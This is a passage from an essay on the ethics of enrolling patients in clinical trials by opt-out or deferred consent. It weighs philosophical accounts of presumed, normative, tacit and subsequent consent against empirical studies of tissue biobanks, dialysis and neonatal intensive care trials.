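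Gill does not think doctors should treat living patients this way. As MacKay explains, Gill distinguishes two models of respect for autonomy. Under the non-interference model, which Gill accepts for competent people, nobody may interfere with a person's body without explicit permission. This model cannot work for someone who is brain-dead, because others have to do something with the body whether or not the person left instructions. For the brain-dead, Gill therefore uses a second model, under which people should treat the body as the person wished.

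Saunders gives a hypothetical example in which 20% of people would sign up under an opt-in system and 30% would opt out under an opt-out system. These people get what they want under either system. The systems differ only in how they treat the remaining 50%, who would stay silent under both, so opt-out makes fewer mistakes only if most of that group is willing to donate. A poll showing that most of the whole population wants to donate doesn't establish this, because it includes the keenest donors, who would have signed up anyway.

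MacKay's main objection is that Gill has picked the wrong moment, because governments choose how to register donors while those people are still alive and able to answer. MacKay argues that respect for autonomy requires asking them, provided that asking would not be unreasonably burdensome, the decision may actually arise, and people are likely to care about it. For example, a surgeon may work in a community with many Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. If a patient might need a transfusion while unconscious, the surgeon should ask the patient beforehand rather than estimate what most patients would want.

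This objection is persuasive and applies even more strongly to trials, whose participants are usually alive and competent throughout. The researchers' best answer is that asking would cost too much, which is more plausible for LIRE, with its 250,000 patients, than for a trial that enrols a few hundred people who visit the clinic anyway. MacKay does not conclude that opt-out policies are always wrong, since other considerations may outweigh the failure to get consent.

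### Normative consent

Saunders's 2010 defence of opt-out donation relies on an idea from Estlund's *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). Consent can be void, for example if someone gives it under threat. Estlund proposes that a failure to consent can also be void if it is morally wrong. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks Joe still has a duty to obey her, because he was wrong to refuse.

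Saunders applies this to organ donation. A transplant can save a life, and a dead donor loses little, so most people ought to agree to donate, and surgeons may treat them as if they had. People with strong reasons to refuse, such as a religious belief that they must be buried intact to reach the afterlife, have no duty to donate and can opt out. People who are merely squeamish can opt out too. Saunders thinks that they act wrongly, but that their right over their own bodies includes a right to refuse for bad reasons.

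It is hard to see why the squeamish should keep this right, because if a failure to consent is void when it is wrong, an explicit refusal should be void too. Saunders replies that some wrongful refusals, such as a refusal of sex, clearly still count, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what distinguishes them. Estlund makes a similar exception for touching. Even if you ought to let someone touch you, they normally may not do so until you actually agree.

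*Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* criticises the duty itself, which Saunders bases on Peter Singer's principle that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important. The critics argue that almost nothing is as important as preventing a death, so the principle would excuse hardly anyone, apparently not even the religious objectors whom Saunders wants to exempt.

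### Conditions for relying on silence

If researchers want to rely on tacit consent, they need to know when silence counts. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of Simmons's 1976 paper, gives his five conditions. The person must be aware that their consent is in question. They must have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do so. They must know when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy. And it must not have extremely harmful consequences for them. Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow. (David Hume had made a similar point about a man on a ship who can leave only by jumping into the sea.)

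The medical ethicists Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2012), in *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks*, discuss tissue left over from operations and biopsies that hospitals store for research. They call an opt-out "thick" if hospitals make people aware that inclusion is the default, give them adequate information, and offer them a genuine chance to object, with a proper record of objections. They call any other opt-out "thin" and consider it clearly insufficient.

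| | Simmons's conditions | Thick opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | This person knows that their consent is in question | The hospital raises awareness of the default |
| Information | Not on this list, though he requires knowledge of crucial facts for any binding consent | Adequate, with easy access to more |
| Time to object | A reasonable period with a known end | Not specified |
| Means of objecting | Known to the person and reasonably easy | Accessible, with objections recorded |
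| Consequences of objecting | Not extremely harmful | Not specified, except that the possibility must be genuine |

The lists overlap considerably but serve different purposes. Simmons's conditions determine whether a particular person has consented. Giesbertz and colleagues ask whether the procedure is acceptable, which depends mostly on what the hospital does. A hospital could run an excellent opt-out and still have patients who never read or understand the letter. Those patients had a fair opportunity to control what happened to their tissue, but they did not authorise its use.

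Each list also has gaps. Simmons had no reason to mention record-keeping, because a chairman can hear an objection, but a hospital can lose an opt-out form. A thick opt-out with no stated deadline could leave people unsure whether they still have time to object.

### An unread letter, a poster and a nervous patient

The Nudge Study's packet, with its deadline and return form, would satisfy all of Simmons's conditions for someone who read it. Someone who threw it away unopened would not meet the awareness condition, so on his account they did not consent. On Di Nucci's account they probably did, because they had access to dissent and did not use it. Simmons's answer is more convincing here, since nobody has a duty to open letters from researchers.

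Since the researchers could not tell who had read the packet, the trial probably included some people who had authorised their enrolment and others who had not. The US rules that treat opt-out enrolment like a waiver are therefore partly right. Largent and colleagues' objection to those rules holds for people who read the notice, but not for those who didn't, because for them the opt-out was effectively a waiver.

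A poster in a ward is worse, because a sedated patient may never see it and a patient who does may not realise it applies to them. Giesbertz and colleagues say that posters or leaflets in a waiting room are insufficient, and that hospitals should inform patients actively and preferably in person. A phone number and a date would help patients who read the poster, but who reads it is largely luck. Posters are more useful when a committee has already waived consent, as in REDUCE MRSA, because then nobody claims the patients agreed.

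Finally, a patient may have read and understood everything and would rather not take part, but stays silent because she is afraid of offending her doctor, who is running the trial. She has probably consented by Simmons's five conditions, because causing offence is unpleasant but not extremely harmful. Her position resembles that of the board member who did not want to be the only one to object.

If a patient thinks that objecting will get her worse care, that fear could make her silence involuntary even if it is mistaken, and Simmons holds that consent does not bind people who gave it under undue influence. A notice should therefore say that refusing will not affect treatment, and patients should be able to object without confronting their doctor. The Nudge Study's posted form allowed this, but in the TiME trial, patients who wanted shorter dialysis sessions had to raise it with their doctor.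 Fear of offending doctors also affects prior consent, perhaps more seriously, since refusing face to face is harder than returning a form. In this respect, a good opt-out may be better than asking for consent in person.

### Organs, stored tissue and living patients

The arguments for opt-out organ donation depend partly on the donor being dead. Removing organs cannot injure a dead donor, and nobody can ask the donor any more. Patients may also die without a transplant.

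Stored tissue is an intermediate case. Doctors have already removed it for the patient's own care, so research adds no physical burden. The main risks come from information. A genetic study might reveal something disturbing about the patient or their relatives, or affect their insurance or employment. Giesbertz and colleagues therefore require opt-in consent in at least four situations:

- research with higher risks or burdens, such as sequencing a person's whole genome;
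- controversial techniques, such as creating a cell line that can multiply indefinitely;
- sensitive material, such as eggs and sperm;
- some vulnerable patients, such as psychiatric patients, whose ability to understand the information needs checking first.

Researchers may have to contact patients years later to ask about a study that nobody had planned when the hospital stored the tissue. The opt-out applies only to leftover tissue. Giesbertz and colleagues report a strong consensus in favour of asking first when researchers take tissue specifically for a study or enrol people in clinical research.

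Neither of the arguments that dispense with actual consent works well for living participants. Gill excludes competent people from his argument. Normative consent would require a duty to take part in research, which is much more doubtful than a duty to save a life when doing so involves no sacrifice. Some ethicists defend such a duty because everyone benefits from medical knowledge. Others reply that people already contribute through taxes, and that they have no special duty to support research over other good causes, such as giving money for food. Even if the duty exists, Estlund's exception for touching would apply to operations and probably to drugs, though hardly to text messages.

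Tacit consent covers only the people who knew what their silence meant. For everyone else, researchers have to justify an opt-out trial as they would a waiver of consent, by its low risk and its value. Unlike a dead organ donor, a living participant can object later. Researchers can then stop sending text messages or delete data, but they cannot undo an operation or a dose of a drug.

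## Whether people enrolled by default know it and could have refused

An opt-out rate does not show how many people knew they would be enrolled unless they refused. If only 2% opt out of a trial, the researchers may have informed everyone clearly or hardly anyone. To find out, researchers have to question the people who did not opt out, and a few have.

### A trial of three consent procedures

Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016), in *A randomised controlled trial of consent procedures*, studied tissue left over from diagnosis and treatment. Dutch hospitals stored this tissue and let researchers use it unless the patient objected. Rebers and colleagues randomised 1,319 patients at six hospitals to one of three procedures:

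- Opt-in: a doctor or nurse briefly explained how researchers might use leftover tissue, then handed over a five-page leaflet with a consent form and a stamped envelope. Researchers could use the tissue only if the patient returned the form.
- Opt-out with information: patients had the same conversation and a similar leaflet, but needed to return the form only if they wanted to refuse.
- Plain opt-out, the usual practice: staff said nothing about research on leftover tissue, though some hospitals mentioned it in a general leaflet.

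At first, the patients did not know they were in an experiment. Ethics committees waived consent for the randomisation, partly because people who agree to join a study of consent are probably keener on research than most. Six weeks later the researchers sent everyone a questionnaire, and 673 patients (51%) completed it.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out with information | Plain opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 440 | 434 | 445 |
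| Tissue available for research | 267 (60.7%) | 433 (99.8%) | 445 (100%) |
| Patients who actively refused | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients who never returned a form | 172 | 433 | Not applicable |
| Respondents who knew of possible storage | 71% | 71% | 30% |

Only two of the 1,319 patients actively refused. The large difference in available tissue comes almost entirely from people who did nothing. Because assignment was random, about 39% of the patients in the two opt-out groups would probably have ignored an opt-in form as well, so researchers could use their tissue only because of the default.

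Awareness depended on the conversation and the leaflet. It was the same in both groups that received them, whether or not patients had to sign anything. In the group that didn't receive them, it was less than half as high.

If the patients who completed the questionnaire were typical, about 310 of the 445 people in the plain opt-out group did not know that the hospital might store their tissue, and neither did about 125 of the 433 people in the informed opt-out group who stayed silent. These estimates are rough. Patients who completed the questionnaire were probably more attentive than the rest, since 73% of those in the opt-in group had returned their consent form, against 61% of the whole group. That suggests more people were unaware than these estimates show. But some patients may have known at first and forgotten within six weeks, which would mean fewer were unaware at the time. The question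 was also only about storage. A patient can know that a hospital keeps tissue without knowing that the hospital may use it for research unless she objects, so even fewer people may have understood the default.

More than a quarter of respondents did not know about storage even under the informed version, which comes close to the thick opt-out that Giesbertz and colleagues recommend.

### Whether the silent patients would have objected

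People who do not know about an opt-out procedure cannot use it to refuse, but they may not want to refuse. Giving patients the information more than doubled awareness and produced one objection among 434 people. If many patients in the plain opt-out group had opposed research on their tissue, many in the informed group should have opposed it too, and more of them should have returned the form.

Some may have had mild objections and not bothered to act on them. However, 95% of all respondents said that researchers could use their tissue, while 2% said they could not and 3% did not know. About 34 people therefore gave an answer other than yes. Roughly 60 respondents in the opt-in group had not returned their consent form. Even if all 34 were among those 60, more than two in five of the 60 still said yes on the questionnaire, and the true share is probably much higher. A few may have been reporting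 what they thought the hospital was allowed to do rather than what they wanted. Rebers and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who do not return consent forms are mostly nonchalant or short of time.

Inertia therefore meant that opt-in left out many willing patients and opt-out included patients who had never considered the matter. The opt-out default seems to have matched most people's wishes for leftover tissue, but people who did not know there was anything to decide had not given researchers permission. Under the plain opt-out, which had 100% availability, most patients knew nothing about the procedure.

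Asking first also changed whose tissue researchers could study. Older patients and those at non-academic hospitals were more likely to return the consent form. Patients with less education apparently were too, even though the procedure relied on a five-page leaflet. Rebers and colleagues note that consent requirements often skew samples, but the direction of the skew differs between studies, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

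The patients' preferences were unstable. On the questionnaire, 53% preferred opt-in, 31% informed opt-out and 11% plain opt-out. When the researchers interviewed 146 of them by telephone, only 17% preferred opt-in and 37% informed opt-out, while about a third had no clear preference. Part of the change arose because people who favoured informed opt-out were more likely to be among the interviewees. But many interviewees also changed their minds, and only about a quarter of the 65 who had chosen opt-in on the questionnaire still preferred it. Experience mattered too, since 64% of respondents in the opt-in group preferred opt-in, against 43% in the informed opt-out group.

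Rebers and colleagues recommend the informed opt-out. This seems right for leftover tissue, especially as staff reported spending 1.7 minutes per patient on the opt-out procedure, compared with 3.0 minutes for opt-in. It is much less clear whether it would be right for a trial that determines which drug a patient takes.

### Surveys about imaginary trials

Much of the evidence on trials of treatments comes from people's reactions to hypothetical trials. Weinfurt's *Data on Different Approaches to Disclosure* summarises a 2017 experiment that compared several ways of telling people about research on common treatments and getting their permission. Many respondents had trouble understanding randomisation, and many assumed that the research would mean extra visits or phone calls, even when the consent form said there would be none.

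In the same experiment, between 28% and 49% of respondents said they would decline to take part, and the proportion did not depend on whether the trial used opt-in, opt-out or a general notice. Opt-out rates in real trials are far lower, such as 10% in the Nudge Study. One explanation is that refusing in a survey takes no effort, while in a real trial people must find a form and post it. If so, opt-out trials include many people who would rather not take part. Another is that people are warier of a trial described in the abstract than of one their own clinic offers. The studies also involved different treatments, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

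*Streamlined versus traditional consent for low-risk comparative effectiveness trials* (2022) reports a more encouraging experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 2,618 US adults to watch one of seven animated videos. In each, a doctor tells a patient called James that he needs medicine for high blood pressure and that the clinic is comparing two widely used drugs. In six of the videos, the doctor explains that James will be in the study unless he objects. These six differed in what else they included, such as an explanation of why the research matters or an extra reminder that the choice is his. In the seventh, a nurse goes through a long consent form that James must sign to take part.

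Viewers understood the trial well whichever video they saw. Of those who watched an opt-out video, 87% knew that chance would determine James's drug, as did 90% of those who watched the opt-in video. In the 2017 experiment, only 45% of respondents had understood random assignment. The animators illustrated it with a gumball machine, which may have helped. Almost all viewers thought James could easily say no (94% for opt-out and 93% for opt-in). The additional reminder about choice made no measurable difference.

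However, about a quarter of the opt-out viewers believed that James would have to sign a consent form to join, although the doctor in the video says he won't. A patient who believes this will think she can stay out of a trial by not signing anything, when doing nothing enrols her. On MacKay's account of consent, her silence doesn't authorise anything if she doesn't know it will be taken as agreement, even if she understands the drugs and the randomisation perfectly. The researchers suggest that a shortened consent process could end with a simple signature. This would clear up the mistake, but it would also turn the procedure back into prior consent with a shorter form.

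Other surveys have asked people which procedure they want. In *Pragmatic Randomized Trials Without Standard Informed Consent?* (2015), Nayak, Wendler and colleagues asked 2,130 US adults what they would recommend to an ethics committee reviewing a low-risk trial. Each respondent compared written consent with one alternative, either spoken consent or a general notice that research was taking place. In every version, a majority (60% to 72%) recommended written consent. Of the 79% who thought the trials added no risk, 62.5% still recommended written consent. Evidently many people have reasons other than safety for wanting researchers to ask them.

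This does not show that people firmly reject the alternatives. In the seven-video experiment, each viewer saw only one procedure, because people who compare procedures side by side may favour the one they already know. The Dutch patients' changes of mind also suggest caution. Weinfurt cites a 2015 survey in which two-thirds of respondents would accept an alternative to written consent if the research could not otherwise take place, though they preferred a signed form where possible. Still, respondents in the 2017 experiment judged the more passive approaches, such as a general notice or no advance notice, unacceptable for some kinds of trial. People's objection to being enrolled without being told seems more robust than their preference for signed forms.

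None of these surveys can show whether people would notice a real opt-out, because everyone who answers has just read or watched a description of an imaginary trial, whereas many patients never open the letter. Nor can the surveys show whether people who dislike a trial would take the trouble to object, or would feel able to disappoint a doctor they depend on. The 94% who thought refusal would be easy were judging a cartoon patient with a friendly, unhurried doctor, and the video ended before the patient had to answer. The surveys are more informative about misunderstanding. If a quarter of viewers misunderstand the role of a signature after a clear explanation, people who skim a letter at home will probably understand it no better.

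### Dialysis patients on posters and deadlines

*Patient Partner Perspectives Regarding Ethically and Clinically Important Aspects of Trial Design* (Nicholls, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) reports focus groups and interviews with 17 Canadians (14 dialysis patients and three relatives) about an imaginary trial. The trial would raise magnesium in the dialysis fluid at some centres but not others, within the range already in use. The researchers described five versions of the trial, from full written consent to a waiver of consent with no notice.

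Most participants wanted to be able to choose, but they did not reject waivers altogether. Some pointed out that centres already change machines and suppliers without consulting patients, and that few patients know how much magnesium they receive. One participant would accept a waiver for a trial of a process, but not for a trial of something that went into the body. Participants were unsympathetic to the argument that asking for consent would be too expensive or take too long. They also reacted badly to the idea of researchers telling them about the trial only once it was over, which they thought would damage trust.

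Participants raised practical problems with posters. They said dialysis units already have so many signs that another would go unnoticed. Some patients have poor eyesight or do not read English, and frail patients standing on the scales are concentrating on their balance. One participant thought that relying on a poster would look like an attempt to sneak something past patients. Several wanted a letter or a conversation as well.

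They disagreed about how easy opting out should be. One worried that patients who saw the words "opt out" would leave without considering the trial. Another advised against asking a yes-or-no question, because most people "just out of ease I guess choose to do nothing". That prediction is probably correct, and the Dutch results support it, but the advice is troubling because a trial that relies on inertia to keep people in will also keep in some who would rather leave. This is why Simmons's conditions for tacit consent require objecting to be reasonably easy.

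Deadlines raise a similar problem. One participant suggested giving people seven days to call, because people given three months would put it off and then be angry about the result. A short deadline may prompt people to decide, but it leaves too little time for those who are ill, away or slow to open their post. Letting people leave the trial after the deadline reduces this harm.

These 17 people had all advised researchers on dialysis trials, so they probably knew more about research than most patients and may have been more sympathetic to it. They had also just heard a 20- to 30-minute introduction to research ethics and trial design. Even so, some seemed to think their kidney doctor would decide which magnesium level suited them best, which would defeat the purpose of randomising.

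### Opt-out in neonatal intensive care

Two British-led trials tried opt-out enrolment for premature babies and then asked the parents about it. The parents were proxies, deciding on their babies' behalf.

WHEAT was a pilot trial in 11 English neonatal units. It compared continuing and withholding milk feeds around blood transfusions, to see whether withholding them might protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Some units routinely continued feeds and others withheld them. Staff were supposed to give parents a two-page leaflet, explain the trial, and tell them their baby would be in it unless they objected. There was no consent form, and parents could opt out at any time by telling any member of staff.

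McLeish, Alderdice and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process*, interviewed 11 parents and 10 health professionals and found that this was not what usually happened. Ten of the parents said that staff had asked them for an explicit decision. The eleventh could not remember any discussion of the trial. Staff had turned the opt-out into spoken opt-in consent, for three reasons:

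- The electronic patient record required them to enter that parents had consented, and they did not feel able to do so without a clear yes.
- Some lacked confidence in explaining an opt-out, and staff turnover meant that not everyone had received training.
- One thought it unethical to go ahead without asking.

One research nurse described going back and forth to parents for an answer and sometimes feeling "a bit like you were harassing them". The change gave parents a more definite say than the designers had intended, but it removed the main benefit an opt-out might have had for them. Several parents said they would rather not have had to make an active choice while their baby was so ill. Others had never noticed that the leaflet mentioned opting out. Those who had understood the opt-out did not feel that it took away their right to decide.

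Even parents who were asked directly had a patchy understanding of the trial. They said they had asked about risks before deciding, but none mentioned necrotising enterocolitis, the disease the trial aimed to prevent, although the leaflet discussed it clearly. They thought more about whether their babies would be hungry or fail to gain weight.

Some parents also used the opt-out to postpone their decision. They let staff enrol the baby, intending to withdraw if the baby was randomly assigned to the group without feeds. This is a sensible use of a right to leave at any time, but if parents withdraw mainly from one group, the babies who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

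neoGASTRIC is a much larger trial, with more than 60 sites in the UK and Australia. It tests whether nurses need to measure the contents of premature babies' stomachs routinely. According to its protocol, *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, the researchers refined the WHEAT procedure in light of those interviews. Mitchell, Andrzejewska and colleagues (2025), in *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care*, studied how it worked at four UK hospitals. At that point, parents had opted out 152 of 2,043 babies in the whole trial (7.4%). Recruitment was still going on in February 2026, according to NPEU's *neoGASTRIC Trial Protocol Published in Trials* (2026), so the final rate may differ.

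Mitchell and colleagues collected questionnaires from 85 parents. Only 18 (21%) had noticed the posters or banners, although the banners were more than 180 cm tall and prominently placed. Posters and banners alone would therefore have left roughly four in five of these parents unaware of the trial. About 94% recalled receiving written information, and a similar proportion recalled talking to a doctor or nurse.

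Nearly all the parents knew about the trial, but it's less clear whether they understood that their baby would be enrolled unless they refused. One mother, asked whether staff had explained opt-out consent, replied, "No, I thought we opted in." Some nurses also found the procedure confusing, since they had to give parents full information and wait for a response without asking for consent. Others were unsure whether they could randomise a baby before speaking to the parents. Some parents recalled no prior discussion, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute either to this confusion or to the parents forgetting.

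A parent who knows about a trial also needs time and some privacy to refuse. One nurse said that "once I've given the leaflet, I will then randomise them", which may leave little time to object before enrolment, though parents could still withdraw afterwards. Most parents (82%) said staff had approached them at a convenient time, but staff approached some mothers during labour or within hours of the birth, when they were exhausted or affected by pain relief. One mother recalled that a doctor stood waiting for an answer, which made it hard for her and her partner to talk privately. She thought the doctor had explained the trial very well, and they were happy to take part, but she could see how other parents might feel under pressure.

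In one hospital, overwhelmed parents opted out at first and rejoined when staff explained the trial more clearly. Parents who object can be as poorly informed as parents who say nothing, but if they object by mistake, their baby stays in ordinary care, whereas mistaken silence puts the baby into a trial.

Parents at the four hospitals generally supported the procedure because both ways of caring for the baby were already common and seemed to carry little risk. Those who opted out mostly had doubts about the effect on their baby or the use of data, and none complained about the lack of full informed consent. The support for an opt-out is weaker evidence than it seems because it came mainly from parents who had stayed in. Only seven of those who completed the questionnaire had opted out, and none of the 15 interviewed had. Another large gap is that all the parents at the four hospitals spoke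 English. In the WHEAT study, the researchers did not have ethical approval to interview parents who had opted out.

In *How verbal ‘opt out’ was an acceptable alternative to informed consent*, Woolfall and Mitchell (2025) recommend that staff avoid approaching parents during labour or too soon after birth, and pause randomisation if a family needs longer. Waiting will not always be possible, because less premature babies may progress to larger feeds so quickly that they soon stop being eligible. For urgent treatments, Woolfall and Mitchell suggest that researchers consider deferred consent instead.

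### What a low opt-out rate means

People who do not opt out may approve of the trial, not care, or not know about it. Others want to refuse but miss the deadline, find the form too much trouble, or are afraid of annoying their doctor. The trial's records do not show why a given person did not opt out.

Some records also count silence and agreement together. A registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah (2025) describes a study of families approached for WHEAT International, a successor to the pilot. The study's main outcome is the "opt-in rate", which counts parents who consent at some sites and parents who do not opt out at others. A rate of 90% could mean that nine in ten families agreed, or that one in ten opted out and the views of the rest are unknown.

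The proportion of babies enrolled does not show how many parents refused, either. *The WHEAT Pilot Trial* reports that researchers randomised 179 of the 367 very premature babies first admitted to participating units. Without separate counts, we cannot tell how many of the rest were ineligible, how many had families whom staff never approached, and how many had parents who refused.

To separate the explanations, researchers could question a random sample of silent participants soon after the deadline, before they have time to forget:

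| Reason for silence | Knows about the trial and the default? | Answer to a direct request to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes, and can usually say why |
| Indifference | Yes | Does not mind either way |
| Ignorance | No | Could be anything |
| Unspoken objection | Yes | No, and can say what prevented an objection |

Researchers should first ask whether people knew they would be enrolled unless they objected, since many people know that a trial exists without knowing this. They also need to follow up with people who do not reply, because a questionnaire like the Dutch one, which about half of the patients completed, misses many of the people most likely to have ignored the original notice. Telephone interviewers should come from outside the clinical team, because a patient who was afraid to object the first time may be just as afraid to admit it to the same doctor.

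The Dutch interviews showed that people's answers about what they would have wanted depend on how much they have just learned. A better test than asking is to inform silent participants again, give them a real and easy chance to leave, and count how many do. If hardly anyone leaves, probably few of them opposed being enrolled. If many leave, the original opt-out rate was low because people did not know about the trial or found it hard to object.

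Randomising the consent procedure can measure effects that a questionnaire cannot. Comparing opt-in with informed opt-out shows how many people are in a trial only because of the default, which was about 39% in the Dutch study. Comparing informed with plain opt-out shows how many people didn't object only because they were uninformed, which was close to none. Researchers could also randomise how much effort it takes to object, for instance by letting half the participants send a text message and making the other half post a form. If many more people opted out by text, that would mean the form was stopping people who wanted to refuse.

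Researchers can test whether objections work by sending dummy refusals through each route and checking that every one reaches the enrolment list in time. They should also report withdrawals before randomisation separately from those after it, and break down the later ones by treatment group, because parents like those in WHEAT may wait to see which treatment their child gets before deciding whether to withdraw.

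The Dutch trial did enough of this to suggest that few of the people who were unaware would have objected to research on leftover tissue if they had known. The neoGASTRIC questionnaires make it unlikely that most parents of the other 1,891 babies had never heard of the trial, but they do not show how many knew that saying nothing would enrol their child.

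## What consent given afterwards can and cannot authorise

Opt-out enrolment works only if people have time to object. Deferred consent is for emergencies, such as a stroke or cardiac arrest, when there may not be time. Permission normally has to come before the act it permits, so despite the name, it is not obvious that a patient who agrees on Thursday can authorise a drug given on Monday.

### The dispute over the name

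The term "deferred consent" goes back at least to *Deferring Consent with Incompetent Patients in an Intensive Care Unit* (Fost and Robertson, 1980). The same issue of the journal carried an exchange with Beauchamp on the "ambiguities" of deferred consent, so people have argued about the term since at least 1980.

American researchers used deferred consent in trials for cardiac arrest and major trauma, enrolling patients and approaching a legal representative afterwards. After the government adopted the Common Rule in 1991, resuscitation research in the US stopped. Levine (1995) criticised deferred consent in *Research in emergency situations. The role of deferred consent*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association. US regulators then chose to waive consent rather than claim to postpone it. According to UNC Bioethics' *Exception from Informed Consent for Emergency Research*,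 two federal agencies issued rules on 2 October 1996 that let emergency research go ahead without consent in strictly limited circumstances.

Other countries kept the name "deferred consent", and complaints about it continued. The CONNECT study's British guidance on trials with critically ill children, *Research without prior consent (deferred consent) in trials investigating the emergency treatment* (2015), calls the term a misnomer because the child receives the trial treatment before anyone tells the parents about it. The guidance uses "research without prior consent" instead. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, acknowledge the criticism but keep the older term because it is still widely used. The newer term describes what happened more accurately, but it would also fit a trial whose researchers never ask for consent, so "deferred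 consent" remains useful for trials whose researchers ask afterwards.

### What is still open when researchers ask

The CONNECT guidance says that consent given afterwards can cover the use of data already collected and continued participation. It does not claim that this consent covers the treatment already given.

How much a refusal can still change depends on the trial. In a Dutch study described in *Multicentre Randomised trial of Acute Stroke treatment in the Ambulance*, paramedics apply a nitroglycerin patch to people who seem to be having a stroke. If a patient declines, staff stop the treatment immediately, and the researchers ask separately whether they may use the patient's data in coded form. In a trial of a clot-dissolving drug, the treatment is usually over long before the patient can discuss it, so refusing affects only follow-up and data.

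Sometimes researchers seek consent only after the trial procedures have ended. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* (Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues, 2020) examined consent in CERTA, a Swiss trial with 402 adults with impaired consciousness. CERTA tested whether continuous recording of the brain's electrical activity or two 20-minute recordings led to better survival. The recordings ended by the third day, but the researchers approached relatives at about a week, so the relatives could decide only what happened to the data.

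The person who answers is often not the patient, either. CERTA's final analysis included 368 people:

- 77 consented themselves once they had recovered enough;
- 55 consented themselves after a relative had already done so;
- 102 had consent only from a relative or other representative;
- 134 had no consent from anyone, because the ethics committee had waived it for cases such as early death.

Only 132 patients (36%) ever gave their own consent. A relative's answer is a poor substitute. *Protocol for Deferral of Consent in Acute Stroke Trials* (Faris, Dewar and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hypothetical stroke trials in which relatives correctly predicted the patient's choice only about half the time. Most of their errors were refusals on behalf of patients who would have joined.

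### Whether a later yes can justify the earlier act

Philosophers discussed this question in the 1970s in debates about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) built a general theory on this idea. Carter's consent condition, as quoted in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979), is met if the person agrees beforehand, agrees afterwards, or would be disposed to agree afterwards if asked or given some relevant piece of information.

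Van De Veer was unpersuaded, because people who can give up a right still have it until they do so. He found it mysterious how a later decision could remove a right that was in force when someone acted against it. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, summarises two related objections: a theft does not become a loan if the owner later approves, and rights would protect people badly if others could ignore them and wait to see whether the victim later consented.

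The fullest defence of later consent comes from Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone accepts that consent given beforehand can make an act permissible.
2. Its moral force comes from an attitude of not minding the act, which includes giving up any claim to compensation. (He leaves open whether the person must also express this attitude.)
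3. People can have exactly the same attitude after the act.
4. Consent given afterwards can therefore have the same force, unless some objection applies to it and not to prior consent.

Chwang gives an example of his own. A graduate student cited an unpublished draft of his article and then asked him for permission. Chwang had no particular wish to be cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so.

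Being grateful for something is different from not minding it. Van De Veer imagined thugs who knock a man out, which stops him from boarding a plane that later explodes. The man may be delighted that it happened and still demand compensation from them. Chwang agrees, and says that this man has not consented. The distinction matters for trials because a patient who recovers well may say she is glad she took part and still think the doctors should have asked her first.

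The second step of Chwang's argument is the weakest. Giving up a complaint does not show that there was nothing to complain about. If a neighbour breaks my window and I tell him he needn't pay for it, he still broke it without my permission. Chwang suggests that later consent might be a form of forgiveness, but people forgive wrongs, and consent is meant to ensure that no wrong occurs.

Chwang has a better answer to the worry that a person may die before being asked. If permissibility depends on what actually happens, prior consent can also fail through bad luck, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If it depends on what the doctor could reasonably expect, a doctor with good reason to expect consent acted permissibly even if lightning killed the patient before they could give it. He concludes that critics of later consent succeed only by switching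 between these two standards.

In emergency research, though, it is not rare for patients to die before anyone can ask for their consent. *Paramedic Acute Stroke Treatment Assessment (PASTA)*, a British trial protocol, puts early deaths after acute stroke at about 10%. The appeal to reasonable expectations has another drawback, which Chwang accepts. The expectation provides the justification, so the consent itself adds nothing. This is very close to presumed consent. A researcher can be confident that most patients will agree and still know that some will not. In CERTA, 13 of the 145 patients who answered for themselves refused (9%).

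Another approach is to ask what the patient would have said at the time if she had been able to answer. Simmons accepts this kind of hypothetical consent for unconscious accident victims, and it avoids the puzzle about timing. Critics object that an imaginary agreement is not an agreement, and that the patient's reasons for agreeing would justify the decision by themselves, making talk of consent redundant. The second objection seems too strong. Two patients with the same injury may have different values, and there is some value in treating each as they would have wished. But researchers seldom know what a patient would have wished. The CERTA researchers searched for any sign that patients were willing to take part in research and found one for 52 of the 368 (14%). Only two of these came from medical files, and relatives or representatives reported the rest.

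A patient's later answer may not reveal what they would have said earlier, because it may depend on how things turned out. Suppose researchers enrol two people with identical strokes and values. One recovers and approves, while the other wakes up unable to speak clearly and is furious. The researchers did the same thing to both, knowing the same facts, so it would be odd if they had permission from one and wronged the other. The treatment can also affect the answer directly. A drug that restores blood flow to the brain's language areas may enable a patient to say yes when they would otherwise have said nothing.

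Chwang thinks prior consent has a similar weakness, since people also agree to things because they are too optimistic about the future. But people who consent before randomisation don't yet have a treatment, so their answers, however optimistic, cannot depend on which treatment they got or whether it worked, as answers given afterwards can. CERTA lost the data of 17 of the 201 patients in the group with short recordings and 10 of the 201 in the group with continuous recording, because they or their representatives refused or never returned a form. That difference could easily be due to chance, but consent obtained before randomisation could not have produced it.

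A further problem is that if later approval can make an enrolment permissible, later refusal should show that it was wrong, and by then the researchers cannot undo it. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* rejects this reasoning for John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. If we pull him back and he condemns us for it, that doesn't make our interference wrong. This is convincing for the bridge, but a trial patient has a stronger complaint, because the researchers enrolled him partly to benefit future patients.

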